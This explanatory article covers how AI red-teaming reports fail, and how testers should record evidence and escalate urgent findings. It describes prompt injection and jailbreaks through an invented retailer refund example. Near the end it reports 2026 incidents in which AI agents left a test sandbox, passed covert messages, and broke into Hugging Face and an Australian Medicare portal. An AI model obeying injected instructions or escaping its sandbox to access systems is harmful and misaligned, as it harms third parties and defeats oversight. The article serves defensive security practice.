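# Common reporting failures in AI security assessments

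## What an AI security assessment report contains and who acts on it

An AI security assessment is a time-limited test in which people or automated tools attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, and it ends in a written report. The target is usually an application built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text. Such applications include customer-service chatbots and agents that write and run code.

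Testers often call this work red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as its adversary. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the color to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s. For AI systems, the term covers testing for security flaws, such as a leak of customer data, and for harmful outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon.

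Before testing starts, the client and the testers agree on a scope, which defines which systems may be tested, by which methods and on which dates. They also agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may do, when they must stop and whom they must tell. The system owner is the person or team responsible for the tested system and for fixing it.

CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, points out that red teaming only tries to measure security. An assessment makes a system safer only if people act on the report, and many of those people never saw the test.

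### The retailer example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A retailer runs a support assistant that reads the company's help pages and the files that customers upload. It can also issue refunds. A team of testers attacks the assistant and gets four results.

| Result | What the testers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | Uploaded a file with a hidden instruction, 40 times, in staging (a test copy of the live system) | The assistant sent a refund to the wrong account 6 times |
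| B | Tried a jailbreak 40 times | The assistant produced rude text 30 times |
| C | Sent 300 harmful requests | None succeeded |
| D | Noticed a supplier's log store, outside the scope | The store exposed real customer conversations |

Result A is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Result B is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or told it to refuse. Result C is a clean result, meaning a test in which no attempt succeeded. The testers found result D by chance, not by attacking the assistant.

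### How it differs from a penetration test

In a conventional penetration test, security specialists try to break into a computer system. Much of what they look for is either present or absent. For example, a server either accepts a default password or rejects it, and it will keep doing so until somebody changes it.

Attacks on LLMs are harder to reproduce, because LLMs produce text partly by chance and the same input can bring different answers. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), an attack that fails during a test may succeed later on the live system, and one that worked once may not work again. The institute therefore advises testers to decide how many times to repeat each attack. In the retailer example, if the hidden instruction works about 6 times in 40, a tester who tried it once would have had an 85 percent chance of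 seeing nothing wrong. Testers can instead report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successes.

A person, rule or model, called the judge, also has to decide which outputs count as failures. It is easy to check whether a refund reached the wrong account, but rudeness is a matter of opinion. Judging is harder still when the same output can serve good and bad ends, as computer code can. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written for Scale AI, advises testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start, and to have security experts decide whether the code an AI agent built is dangerous. In its tests on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download) produced violations 44 percent of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16 percent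 of the time. A judge using a different definition of a violation would have got different percentages from the same answers.

Repairs to an LLM are also less certain. Replacing a default password closes that hole, but the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that none of the common LLM defenses (input filters, output filters, and a second model that looks for attacks) is sure to stop a threat. It recommends using several layers of defense and tuning them continually. A retest, in which testers repeat an attack after a fix, may therefore find a lower success rate rather than zero. If the retailer's engineers add a filter and the hidden instruction then works once in 40 attempts, the filter has probably helped, but the attack can still misdirect money.

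CSET notes that testers can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that there is none. This limit applies to both kinds of test, so Result C describes only the 300 requests tested.

### What goes into the report

Layouts differ, but most of what readers need fits under six headings. The summary gives the main risks and the decisions they call for. The scope section records what the testers examined, in which version, and what they did not test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers should name any significant risk they knowingly did not probe, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether the results apply to their own use of the system. The method section covers how the testers attacked, how often, and who or what judged the outcome. The findings and recommendations follow, and the appendices hold lengthy evidence, such as logs and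 full conversations.

A finding describes one weakness the testers identified, with evidence, a severity rating and a recommendation. The severity rating shows how serious the weakness is, based on its likelihood and consequences. For each successful attack, the Japan AI Safety Institute asks for the attacker's aim, the actual inputs and responses, the reason the testers judged the attack successful, and the resulting risk. It also asks whether the system's operators noticed the attack and what might fix the problem.

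Software can now assemble much of this. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that turns every attack into a record with these parts:

- a severity level, from "critical" down to "info"
- a score between 0 and 1 for how fully the target complied
- the attacker's best prompt and the target's response
- the attack method and the scoring method
- tags that link the finding to published security frameworks
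- a link to the full conversation

That is good evidence, and an engineer could work from it. But the list has no entry for a proposed fix or for whether anyone at the company noticed the attack. Supplying either requires someone who knows the system and the organization around it.

### Who reads it, and what they decide

Executives decide whether to release the system, delay it, restrict it or pay for repairs. Engineers have to reproduce the attack, decide what to change and check that the change worked. Risk and compliance staff decide whether the organization can accept the remaining risk and whether it has a legal or contractual duty to tell anyone.

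At the retailer, these readers need different things from the same test. An executive must decide whether the assistant should keep issuing refunds while engineers work on A. The engineers need the uploaded file and the staging settings. D is urgent for the compliance officer because the exposed customer conversations may require the retailer to notify a regulator or the customers.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), an annex to the main guide, describes two reports. The testers write the first to establish facts, and the system owner checks it for errors. The system owner then writes a final report on what those facts mean for the business, which goes to executives if necessary. Afterward, the system owner discusses an improvement plan with the security and risk departments, and the executives approve it.

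This division makes sense because testers know what an attack did but may not know what a misdirected refund costs the company. However, it puts the system owner between the testers and the executives, and the owner may be reluctant to report that the product isn't ready. Feffer and colleagues saw a similar problem with internal red teams, whose conflicts of interest may keep them from ever recommending that a company block a release. Outside teams are freer to recommend it but often can't enforce it. Testers found problematic behavior in all six exercises that the researchers examined, and none of the developers decided against release. The developers proposed or adopted other measures to reduce the harm. That may have been reasonable, but it was often hard to tell from what they published.

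Majumdar and colleagues say that after an assessment, the organization should track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix has not caused a new one. Without these steps, they argue, the assessment is only a performance.

### Four ways a report can fail its readers

Some reports put the most serious risk so late that a busy reader never reaches it. Recommendations may be too vague for an engineer to know what to change or when the work is done. Claims may lack supporting evidence, and problems outside the agreed scope may never reach anyone who could deal with them.

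In the invented example, the retailer's testers make all four mistakes in one draft. They put the misdirected refunds (A) on page 31 and rate them "medium." They recommend that the retailer "improve input validation," which is vague advice for an assistant that has to read whatever customers upload. Based on C, they call the assistant "resistant to harmful requests." They leave the exposed conversations (D) in a footnote, when they should have escalated them by telling a named person immediately, without waiting for the report.

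The testers included every result in the draft and made nothing up, but a reader would need patience to find them all. People who had to act on the draft would probably make the wrong decisions.

### What guidance exists, and what has changed since 2024

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed public accounts of six red-teaming exercises, which covered GPT-4, Bing Chat, Gopher, two versions of Claude, and a range of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. They found no standard procedure or requirement for reporting, and no standard for reporting the effect of fixes. The organizers published specific examples of harmful behavior from only three of the exercises, and the full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, from only one. The researchers proposed questions for future exercises, including who may see the report, who is in charge of each fix, and how anyone will know whether it worked.

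Detailed guidance has appeared since. The Japan AI Safety Institute wrote its guide in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025, after a trial on an LLM system that looks up documents to answer questions. It divides the work into 15 steps:

| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Planning and preparation | 1. Decide to launch the red team. 2. Find budget, staff and, if necessary, an outside firm. 3. Plan. 4. Prepare the test environment. 5. Confirm whom to alert if something goes wrong. |
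| Attacks | 6. Develop risk scenarios. 7. Turn them into attack scenarios. 8. Carry out the attacks. 9. Keep records. 10. Close temporary accounts and restore settings. |
| Reporting and improvement | 11. Analyze the results. 12. Write and review the testers' report. 13. Write the final report. 14. Plan and make improvements. 15. Follow up, with a new test if necessary. |

A third of the steps come after the attacks end, but two that are very important to the report come earlier. Testers decide how to send urgent warnings at step 5, before the first attack, and collect evidence at step 9, during the test.

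The other main source is the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP (2025) announced a guide to red teaming generative AI that January. A more hands-on successor, OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), opened for public comment in mid-2026. Its eight phases are planning, reconnaissance, mapping the places open to attack, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, says that the reporting phase should produce reproducible scores that testers can explain to executives, engineers and compliance staff. In the final phase, testers pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it, and engineers add the successful attacks to the automatic tests they run on new versions of the software.

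Neither document is a formal standard. ISO, the international standards body, registered a specification for red teaming AI systems in April 2025, but it was still in development in 2026.

Published practice has changed less than the advice. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the instructions behind 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some teams published their instructions in full, some withheld them for fear of misuse, and others mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

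The researchers conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without the attacker's instructions that produced it. They gave an AI attacker 45 versions of its instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples, and 14.4 percent when they did not. Part of that gap may come from other differences between the templates, since only certain templates included examples. But the researchers varied the type of harm directly, which shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model.

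Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that public reporting on outside audits of the leading AI developers is still inconsistent, and cites analyses that found its quality has declined. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 101,955 published results of AI evaluations, a much wider field than security, and nearly all of them lack information needed to rerun the test. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. On average, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6 percent of the basic details needed to reproduce their results, and the developers supplied none.

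All of this evidence comes from public documents, and a confidential report to a client may be much more detailed. The retailer's engineers, for example, would expect to see the file that misdirected the refunds.

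## Recording evidence that others can reproduce

To reproduce the attack, the retailer's engineers need the file, but they also need to know what else was in the conversation, which model read the file and how often the attack failed. Testers have to save these details during the test because many soon disappear. For example, the Japan AI Safety Institute has testers ask the client, once the attacks end, to remove the testers' temporary accounts and restore any defenses the client relaxed for the test.

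A good record lets readers replay an attack by stepping through the logs, so they can check whether the testers described it accurately. It also lets engineers rerun the attack by sending the same inputs to the system again and counting the results, which shows whether the system is still vulnerable.

### Why one screenshot is not enough

A screenshot shows that some text appeared once. It leaves out earlier text that scrolled out of view, the settings that produced the answer and any failed attempts. cph-sec's *Reporting and Communication*, a chapter in an online handbook for AI red teamers, rejects a single screenshot as proof and tells testers to give a count, such as 15 successes in 20 attempts.

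In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much answers vary by sending 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and a seed is the number that starts the random process. An AI judge labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests got more than one label.

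With the temperature set to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, between 5 and 12 percent of requests still changed label across five runs, though some of those changes came from the judge. The models were much smaller than those behind most commercial assistants, and Larsen used plain requests with no attack technique, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or to actual attacks. Still, a tester with one screenshot can't tell whether the model gives that answer every time or once in 20.

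Some organizations set a minimum reproduction rate. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a program for outside researchers who find problems in its products, accepts reports of text that hijacks a user's agent only if the behavior is reproducible at least half the time. Result A in the invented retailer example, with 6 successes in 40 attempts, would not qualify.

That threshold is a poor way to judge how dangerous a weakness is, though it may be sensible for a company sorting through reports from strangers. If the hidden instruction works 15 percent of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who uploads the file five times has about a 56 percent chance of getting at least one refund. An assessment report should include a weakness like that and state how many attempts succeeded out of the total.

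### What to record for each finding

Testers should save every message and file exactly as sent, in order, with every unedited response. An engineer can't resend a prompt recorded only as "a role-play prompt," and cph-sec warns that the same text can work in one interface and fail in another. Many attacks build up over several messages, so the last exchange may make no sense without the earlier ones. The handbook describes an unsourced case in which an attacker extracted database credentials through a long "game," and the defenders missed it because their logs kept only the first turn.

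If the assistant can act, the record also needs to include its tool calls (the requests it sends to other software), the replies, and proof of the effect from the system that received the request, such as an entry in a payment ledger. False findings can arise when an assistant tells a customer that it has issued a refund but hasn't. The Japan AI Safety Institute has testers get the harmful output from the model and then check whether it does any damage in the system as a whole.

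Testers should record the model's full version name, the date and time of each attempt, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. They should also record the sampling settings, including the temperature, the seed (if the provider allows one) and the maximum response length.

The maximum response length is easy to overlook. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) gave 11 models the same task under two limits. Eight ran out of space at 1,500 tokens (word fragments) and returned unusable answers, but all 11 returned usable answers at 8,000. If a model runs out of space halfway through a harmful answer, a judge may count the attack as a failure.

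The starting state is the state of the system before the attack began, including the tester's account and permissions, the data already stored, anything the assistant retained from earlier sessions, and which filters were on. If the testers planted a document for the assistant to find, they need to keep the document and note where they put it. An engineer whose account lacks one of the tester's permissions might fail to reproduce the attack and conclude that the testers were wrong.

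Finally, testers should count every attempt, state the rule they used to decide which ones succeeded, and record errors separately from failed attacks. Sarkar originally reported that models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible, but withdrew the claim after a second look. The more likely cause was Sarkar's own software, which timed out after 60 seconds and logged slow answers as connection failures. In a security test, the same fault could make a slow but successful attack look like evidence that the system is safe.

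### The refund attack, recorded badly and well

In the invented example, the testers' first draft supports result A with a screenshot of the assistant confirming a refund, with the caption "A malicious file caused the assistant to refund the wrong account. Reproduced several times." An engineer can't rerun the attack from the screenshot and caption, and may reasonably suspect that no money moved. The testers then use their logs to write a complete record.

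| Item | First draft | Complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "A malicious file" | The file itself and the message that asked the assistant to read it, both in a restricted annex |
| Outputs | One cropped screenshot | All 40 conversations, unedited |
| Tool calls | Nothing | Every refund request, with the amount and the destination account |
| Model and date | "The production LLM" | The provider's full version name, and the time of each attempt on October 13, 2026 |
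| System prompt and settings | Nothing | Full prompt in the annex; temperature 0.7; limit of 2,000 tokens; no seed available |
| Starting state | "Staging" | A new test customer with one paid order, an empty conversation and the upload filter on, reset before each attempt |
| Attempts | "Several times" | 40 attempts: 6 misdirected refunds, 31 in which the assistant ignored the instruction, 3 in which it passed the case to staff, no errors |
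| Reason for calling it a success | Nothing | The refund went to an account that did not belong to the customer |
| Effect | The same screenshot | Six entries in the staging payment ledger that match six tool calls |
| Detection | Nothing | Unknown, because the retailer turns off fraud alerts in staging |

The complete record is less dramatic than the draft because it includes 34 failed attempts and the possibility that the live system's fraud alerts would catch the attack. But engineers can use it to compare the six successes with the failures and look for a cause, and executives can see that someone should test the alerts.

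### Collecting the record during the test

In step 9 of its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute says testers who use automated tools should save all the logs those tools can produce. For manual tests, it recommends a proxy, a program that sits between the tester and the system and copies every attack that passes through. When an attack succeeds, testers should also save screenshots of the output, information about the extent of the damage, and any other traces that show the attack worked.

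A proxy on the tester's side captures what the tester and the assistant send each other, but usually not what the assistant sends to the refund system behind it. Only the system owner can supply logs of that traffic, so testers should arrange access to them before the first attack.

Step 12 covers the testers' report, which should give the date and time, the preconditions and the route the attacker took into the system. The report must also explain why the testers called an attack successful, so that readers can disagree if they see reason to.

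Testers need the exact time of each attempt so that they can match it to the operator's alerts and find out whether the operator detected the attack. The answer can change what the retailer does next. If the fraud team would spot and reverse a misdirected refund within an hour, the retailer might keep refunds running while engineers work on a fix.

The institute tells organizations to protect these records and keep them for a set period. After a fix, engineers use the records to repeat the attack.

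### When the provider changes the model

By the time engineers run a retest, the model may have changed or disappeared. Sarkar measured how consistently eight open models, all running on one commercial service, could describe the structure of a prompt. The measurements ended on June 11, 2026, and on July 15 the service withdrew four of the eight models. Of the 15 models Sarkar tried or considered, 10 were gone by mid-August.

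Nobody can repeat that study on the same service. Sarkar could still recheck the conclusions and correct several because the raw outputs survived. Sarkar estimates that half the paper would have been untestable from the summary tables alone.

A provider can also change a model and keep its name. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, tested how much such changes affect attacks. They put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The success rate was 4.63 percent against one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11 percent against a later one. Versions of GPT-4 Turbo differed much less, with rates from 1.81 to 2.31 percent. All of these models are old now, but a success rate reported only for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have been off by a factor of more than three.

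Open-weight models pose a similar problem because people often run compressed copies that store the model's numbers less precisely. Evertz and colleagues attacked two copies of CodeLlama 7B from different sources, both compressed to 4 bits. The attacks succeeded about 15 percent of the time on one and 58 percent on the other.

Testers who use a model as the judge need to record its version as well. In a separate experiment, Evertz and colleagues used different versions of GPT-4 to detect hateful posts. One version caught 82 percent and another caught 41 percent.

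Testers can't control changes to a hosted model, but they can disclose that their results may not be reproducible. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt attacks and defenses, treats results from hosted models as "timestamp-anchored measurements," which describe the model on the day of the test. Exact reruns are possible only when testers run the model themselves and keep the hardware, software and settings the same. Even with a precise record, an outsider can't verify which model answered. Sarkar points out that an unannounced update would look just like ordinary random variation.

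Model updates can make retests misleading. If the retailer's new filter seems to cut misdirected refunds from six to one, but the provider updated the model between the two tests, the filter may have done nothing. The engineers can check by running the attack again in staging with the filter off, on the same day as the retest.

### What published reports leave out

Evertz and colleagues also reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that they found at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 (73.6 percent) did not identify the model precisely enough to reproduce the work, and another nine had the problem in part. None of the 72 discussed the problem, even though all had passed peer review.

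The wider field of AI evaluation has the same gaps. For ordinary tests, *Evaluation Cards* checks whether published results include only two details, the temperature and the maximum response length. The temperature was missing from 93.9 percent of results and the maximum length from 95.6 percent. Tests of agents should also state the evaluation plan and its limits, but none did. Many of these results come from public leaderboards, so some evaluators may have recorded the details without publishing them.

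In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They ask developers to state the exact model version tested, whether it matches the public one, which safeguards were on and how many times they ran the test. The standard covers fixed sets of questions, and the researchers warn that it is not sufficient for red teaming, but those four details would still improve most security reports.

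A report can include every detail and still be wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of AI governance tools, looked at evaluation reporting by three vendors and found that none cryptographically signs its results. A signature would let readers confirm who issued a result and that nobody had altered it since. Without one, they have to trust the vendor to be honest and complete. They would still need some of that trust with a signature, because a vendor can also sign the results of a bad test.

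### Warning signs when hiring testers

A client can avoid many of these problems by asking about evidence before it signs a contract. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026), published that February, is a guide for companies choosing a testing firm or an automated tool. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes its main warning signs:

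- scores that come with no explanation of how the vendor calculated severity or how anyone could reproduce the result
- stock collections of jailbreaks that the vendor presents as original work
- promises of one-click testing or complete coverage
- tests that look only at what the model writes and ignore tool calls

OWASP looks for vendors whose staff verify severe findings by hand and whose logs allow "deterministic replay" of multi-step attacks. For a hosted model, this is best read as replaying what the log recorded, because the model may not give the same answers if the attack is run again.

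The German testing firm usd agrees that vendors should supply clear logs of attack attempts and success rates, but its *How to Choose the Right Partner* (2026) argues that the OWASP guide gives automated tools too much prominence. It also objects to the guide's division of AI systems into simple and advanced, because even a basic chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. usd has a commercial interest in the first complaint, since it sells the expert-led testing that it recommends. The second complaint is fair, because the retailer's support assistant looks like an ordinary customer service chatbot but can send money.

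A buyer can also check a vendor's reporting by asking for a sample finding from a demonstration system and giving it to an engineer who has never seen the attack. If the engineer can't rerun the attack without calling the vendor, the buyer's own report will probably have the same problem.

### What to withhold, and from whom

A complete record is dangerous to leave unsecured because it may contain customers' personal data, passwords and a working attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore wants the report itself kept under strict security.

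Personal data and secrets are the easier case, because readers rarely need them. An engineer has to know that the assistant revealed a card number, but not the number itself. cph-sec recommends placeholders that name the type of data removed. Numbering the placeholders also lets readers see whether ten leaked messages came from ten customers or from one. If a password or access key leaked, the testers should separately tell the system owner which credential to replace.

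Attack text is harder to handle because the retailer's engineers need it to rerun the attack, but anyone else who has the file from result A could try it on the live assistant until the retailer fixes the problem. It might also work on other companies' assistants. Feffer and colleagues accept that publishing exact prompts can be risky, depending on the harm and the audience, but they want safety teams, regulators and reviewers to know the instructions behind a result. So testers should keep the text and decide who gets it.

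Assessors can put the evidence needed to reproduce a finding in a restricted annex. For example, they might explain in the main report that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can redirect a refund, and put the file, the system prompt and the full conversations in the annex. Only named people receive the annex. The system owner gets the complete log and keeps it for the retest.

The testers may hold a copy too, so OWASP tells buyers to ask how long a vendor keeps data, who can see it and whether outside model providers receive it. Buyers could easily forget to ask about model providers, but testers who use a hosted model to judge the assistant's answers may be sending customer conversations to another company.

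Secrecy can also hide weak evidence. A vendor may call its logs sensitive when they are only incomplete, and a system owner who holds the only full copy has a reason to play down what is in it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the published report. The retailer could ask a second testing firm to review the details and provide the statement.

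McCaslin and colleagues also show how to redact an example without making it useless. In their sample question about modifying a pathogen, they black out the dangerous parts but leave the structure of the question and answer visible. They note roughly how many words they removed from the longest passages. They also report that the question ranks in the 54th percentile for difficulty, so readers know it is not unusually easy or hard.

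An outside reader can check much of the assessment even without the annex. The main report can still give the model version, dates, settings, rule for success and number of attempts, and the reader can check whether the successes, failures and errors add up to that number. Testers can also publish a hash of the log, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. A regulator that later obtains the log can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the file, although this can't show that the log was accurate when the hash was made.

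The reader also can't check how the judge classified outputs that the testers withheld. This matters little for result A, because an independent reviewer could confirm six ledger entries in a few minutes. It matters more for the rude replies in result B, so the testers should publish as many of those as they safely can.

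## Escalating urgent and out-of-scope problems before the report is finished

An assessment report can take weeks to write, check and approve, which is too slow if an attacker could steal money or read private data today. In the invented retailer example, strangers can keep reading customer conversations in the supplier's log store (result D) while the testers wait to report it.

Testers should share any serious and urgent vulnerability immediately, without waiting for the report, as the Japan AI Safety Institute says in step 11 of its guide. The first warning can be short and leave questions open, because the testers can set out the details in the report.

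### A scope limits attacks, not warnings

Only the owner of a system can give permission to attack it, so an assessment needs a scope. The retailer can let testers attack its own assistant, but not a supplier's log store. Telling the retailer that the log store is open isn't an attack, though, so the scope is no reason for testers to keep quiet about it.

The rules of engagement should make this explicit before the first attack. At step 5, the institute has the testers and the client agree on the damage they expect, the criteria for stopping or continuing, and the procedure for repairing anything that breaks. The client doesn't need to invent a new procedure if it already has one for security incidents. For the retailer, the written rules could include:

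- a contact and a deputy, with phone numbers that somebody answers at night and on weekends
- the kinds of problem that require a call, such as exposed customer data or a way to take money from the live system
- who can pause the test, and who can restart it
- who informs suppliers, customers and regulators
- what evidence the testers may keep
- whom the testers may approach if the contact doesn't respond

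At step 4, the institute also has testers follow the terms of use of any outside services and notify organizations whose systems the attacks could affect. A supplier that has already heard from the testers will probably take a later warning more seriously.

### What to do when a problem turns up

The procedure is the same for most discoveries:

1. Stop the activity that revealed the problem. If it might be causing damage, stop the whole test.
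2. Keep the minimum evidence: the system's address, the time, the account in use and, where the law allows, one screenshot with personal details blanked out.
3. Probe no further. Don't try a password, open a second record or measure how much data there is.
4. Call the named contact, then confirm the call in writing.
5. Log the time of the discovery, the call and the reply.
6. Agree who will inform any third party, and by when.
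7. Record the matter in the report, including anything that nobody has resolved.

The third step is hard for testers, who normally try to show how much damage a weakness could do. A single screenshot is enough for a warning, even though a finding needs stronger evidence. A tester doesn't need to open a hundred records to find out how many the store holds, because the owner can look that up, and opening them makes the exposure worse.

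Testers also need to reach a person, because an email may go unread. They should say how sure they are and what they haven't checked. A false alarm might take up an afternoon of the retailer's engineers' time, which is usually less harmful than a week of exposure. But the contact would start ignoring the testers after too many false alarms, so the rules need a threshold for escalation. In the invented example, the rude text in result B can wait for the report.

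### Five situations that need different handling

The first call and the precautions depend on what the testers have found. All the examples in this table are invented.

| Situation | At the retailer | Whom to tell first | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent flaw in scope | Result A, if the live assistant can also misdirect refunds | The system owner | Continue in staging only if the owner agrees |
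| A flaw in another of the client's systems | A payroll page that opens without a password | The client's contact, who finds the page's owner | Don't test it unless the client extends the scope in writing |
| A flaw in a supplier's system | The open log store in result D | The client's contact, who tells the supplier | Don't test it, because the client can't authorize that |
| Signs of an existing intrusion | An administrator account that nobody recognizes | The client's security incident team, by phone | Pause the test and delete nothing |
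| Illegal content or personal data | An uploaded file that contains child abuse images, or the conversations in result D | The client's lawyer or privacy officer | Don't copy or forward it |

Result D belongs in two rows, since the store is a supplier's system and it holds personal data. The testers should take both precautions.

Signs of an intrusion are easy to misread during a test. An unfamiliar account may be one that another tester created, so the team should check the times against its own log before raising an alarm, provided this takes minutes rather than days. Mistaking a real attacker for part of the test is more dangerous. This can happen because staff expect strange traffic, and the Japan AI Safety Institute lets testers ask the client to suppress some security alerts during an assessment. The institute therefore wants the team to prepare for a real attack during the test. If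 there are signs of one, testers should avoid the company's email and chat, which the intruder may be reading.

Illegal content is the exception to the rule about keeping evidence. Possessing a copy of child sexual abuse material can be a crime, even for someone who means to report it. Testers should write down where and when they saw the material, take no screenshot, and let the client's lawyer arrange a report to the police or a recognized hotline. Reports usually go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

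### The Hugging Face case: an early warning that stopped too low

Two incidents in 2026 show what can go wrong between noticing a problem and telling the people it affects. In both, OpenAI was training or evaluating its own models, rather than undergoing an outside assessment, when the models got into systems that nobody had agreed to test.

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the isolated environment where they were taking a cybersecurity test and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the first victim. OpenAI's technical report gives a detailed account of who knew what.

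Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it shouldn't have and use an improvised message board where agents left notes for each other. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using a software package store, Artifactory, to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

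The package store crashed on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline. OpenAI promptly reported the vulnerability to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, on July 6. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, and cybersecurity testing resumed on July 7.

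The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. On July 17, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents might be responsible.

That discovery followed another alert on July 19. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face before they finished investigating. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package store, so the two companies could connect their evidence. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21.

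OpenAI told the victim the same day it suspected a connection, but internal escalation had failed earlier. People had noticed agents crossing a boundary in May and June, but the information didn't reach anyone with both the authority to stop the work and the knowledge to see what it meant. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Nobody can know whether stopping the test on June 27 would have protected Hugging Face. The agents got out in July through a different, previously unknown vulnerability, so a brief pause might only have delayed them. A pause long enough for someone to understand the message board would have been more likely to work.

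OpenAI has since been writing an escalation protocol for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior its developers didn't intend. The protocol will set the severity levels that trigger escalation and specify which teams must take part, who can pause the work, and who coordinates notices to affected parties. A testing firm could put most of this in its rules of engagement. An on-call engineer who sees a test leave its agreed boundary shouldn't be able to decide alone to let it continue.

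Hugging Face, the victim, also had to improve its own escalation. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes new alerting that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had first got into its production systems on a Saturday. The company also reported the incident to law enforcement.

### The Medicare case: a late email to a public inbox

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, learned of the breach in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament.

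| Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent got into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff found the email during a daily check |
| September 14 | Staff began to check whether the vulnerability was real |
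| September 15 | They confirmed it |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident |

At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on September 24, Anthony Albanese dated the breach to June 18, the date in the United States when it happened. He said that Services Australia had reported OpenAI's notice to the country's cybersecurity agency on September 15. He also objected to how OpenAI had told the government and how long it had taken to do so.

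By the prime minister's dates, the email arrived 84 days after the breach. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found out through a review of old training and evaluation runs. Faster escalation could not have helped before then, though better monitoring might have. The company then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that summarizes OpenAI's account, this second delay happened because the company wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed description. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Testers who save an urgent problem for the report make the same mistake, usually because they also want to get the facts right first.

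The email was reasonably informative. OpenAI described the vulnerability, said that the model had read internal files and created a small test file, reported no evidence that the model had read patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But the tone was calmer than the event deserved. The email presented the event as a "security vulnerability", although it was also a break-in by OpenAI's own software.

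But the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and they didn't open it for almost 36 hours. A phone call to the agency's security team or a request for confirmation could have avoided that delay. The government was slow as well. Bot Mutiny cites Guardian reporting that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, 12 days after OpenAI offered them.

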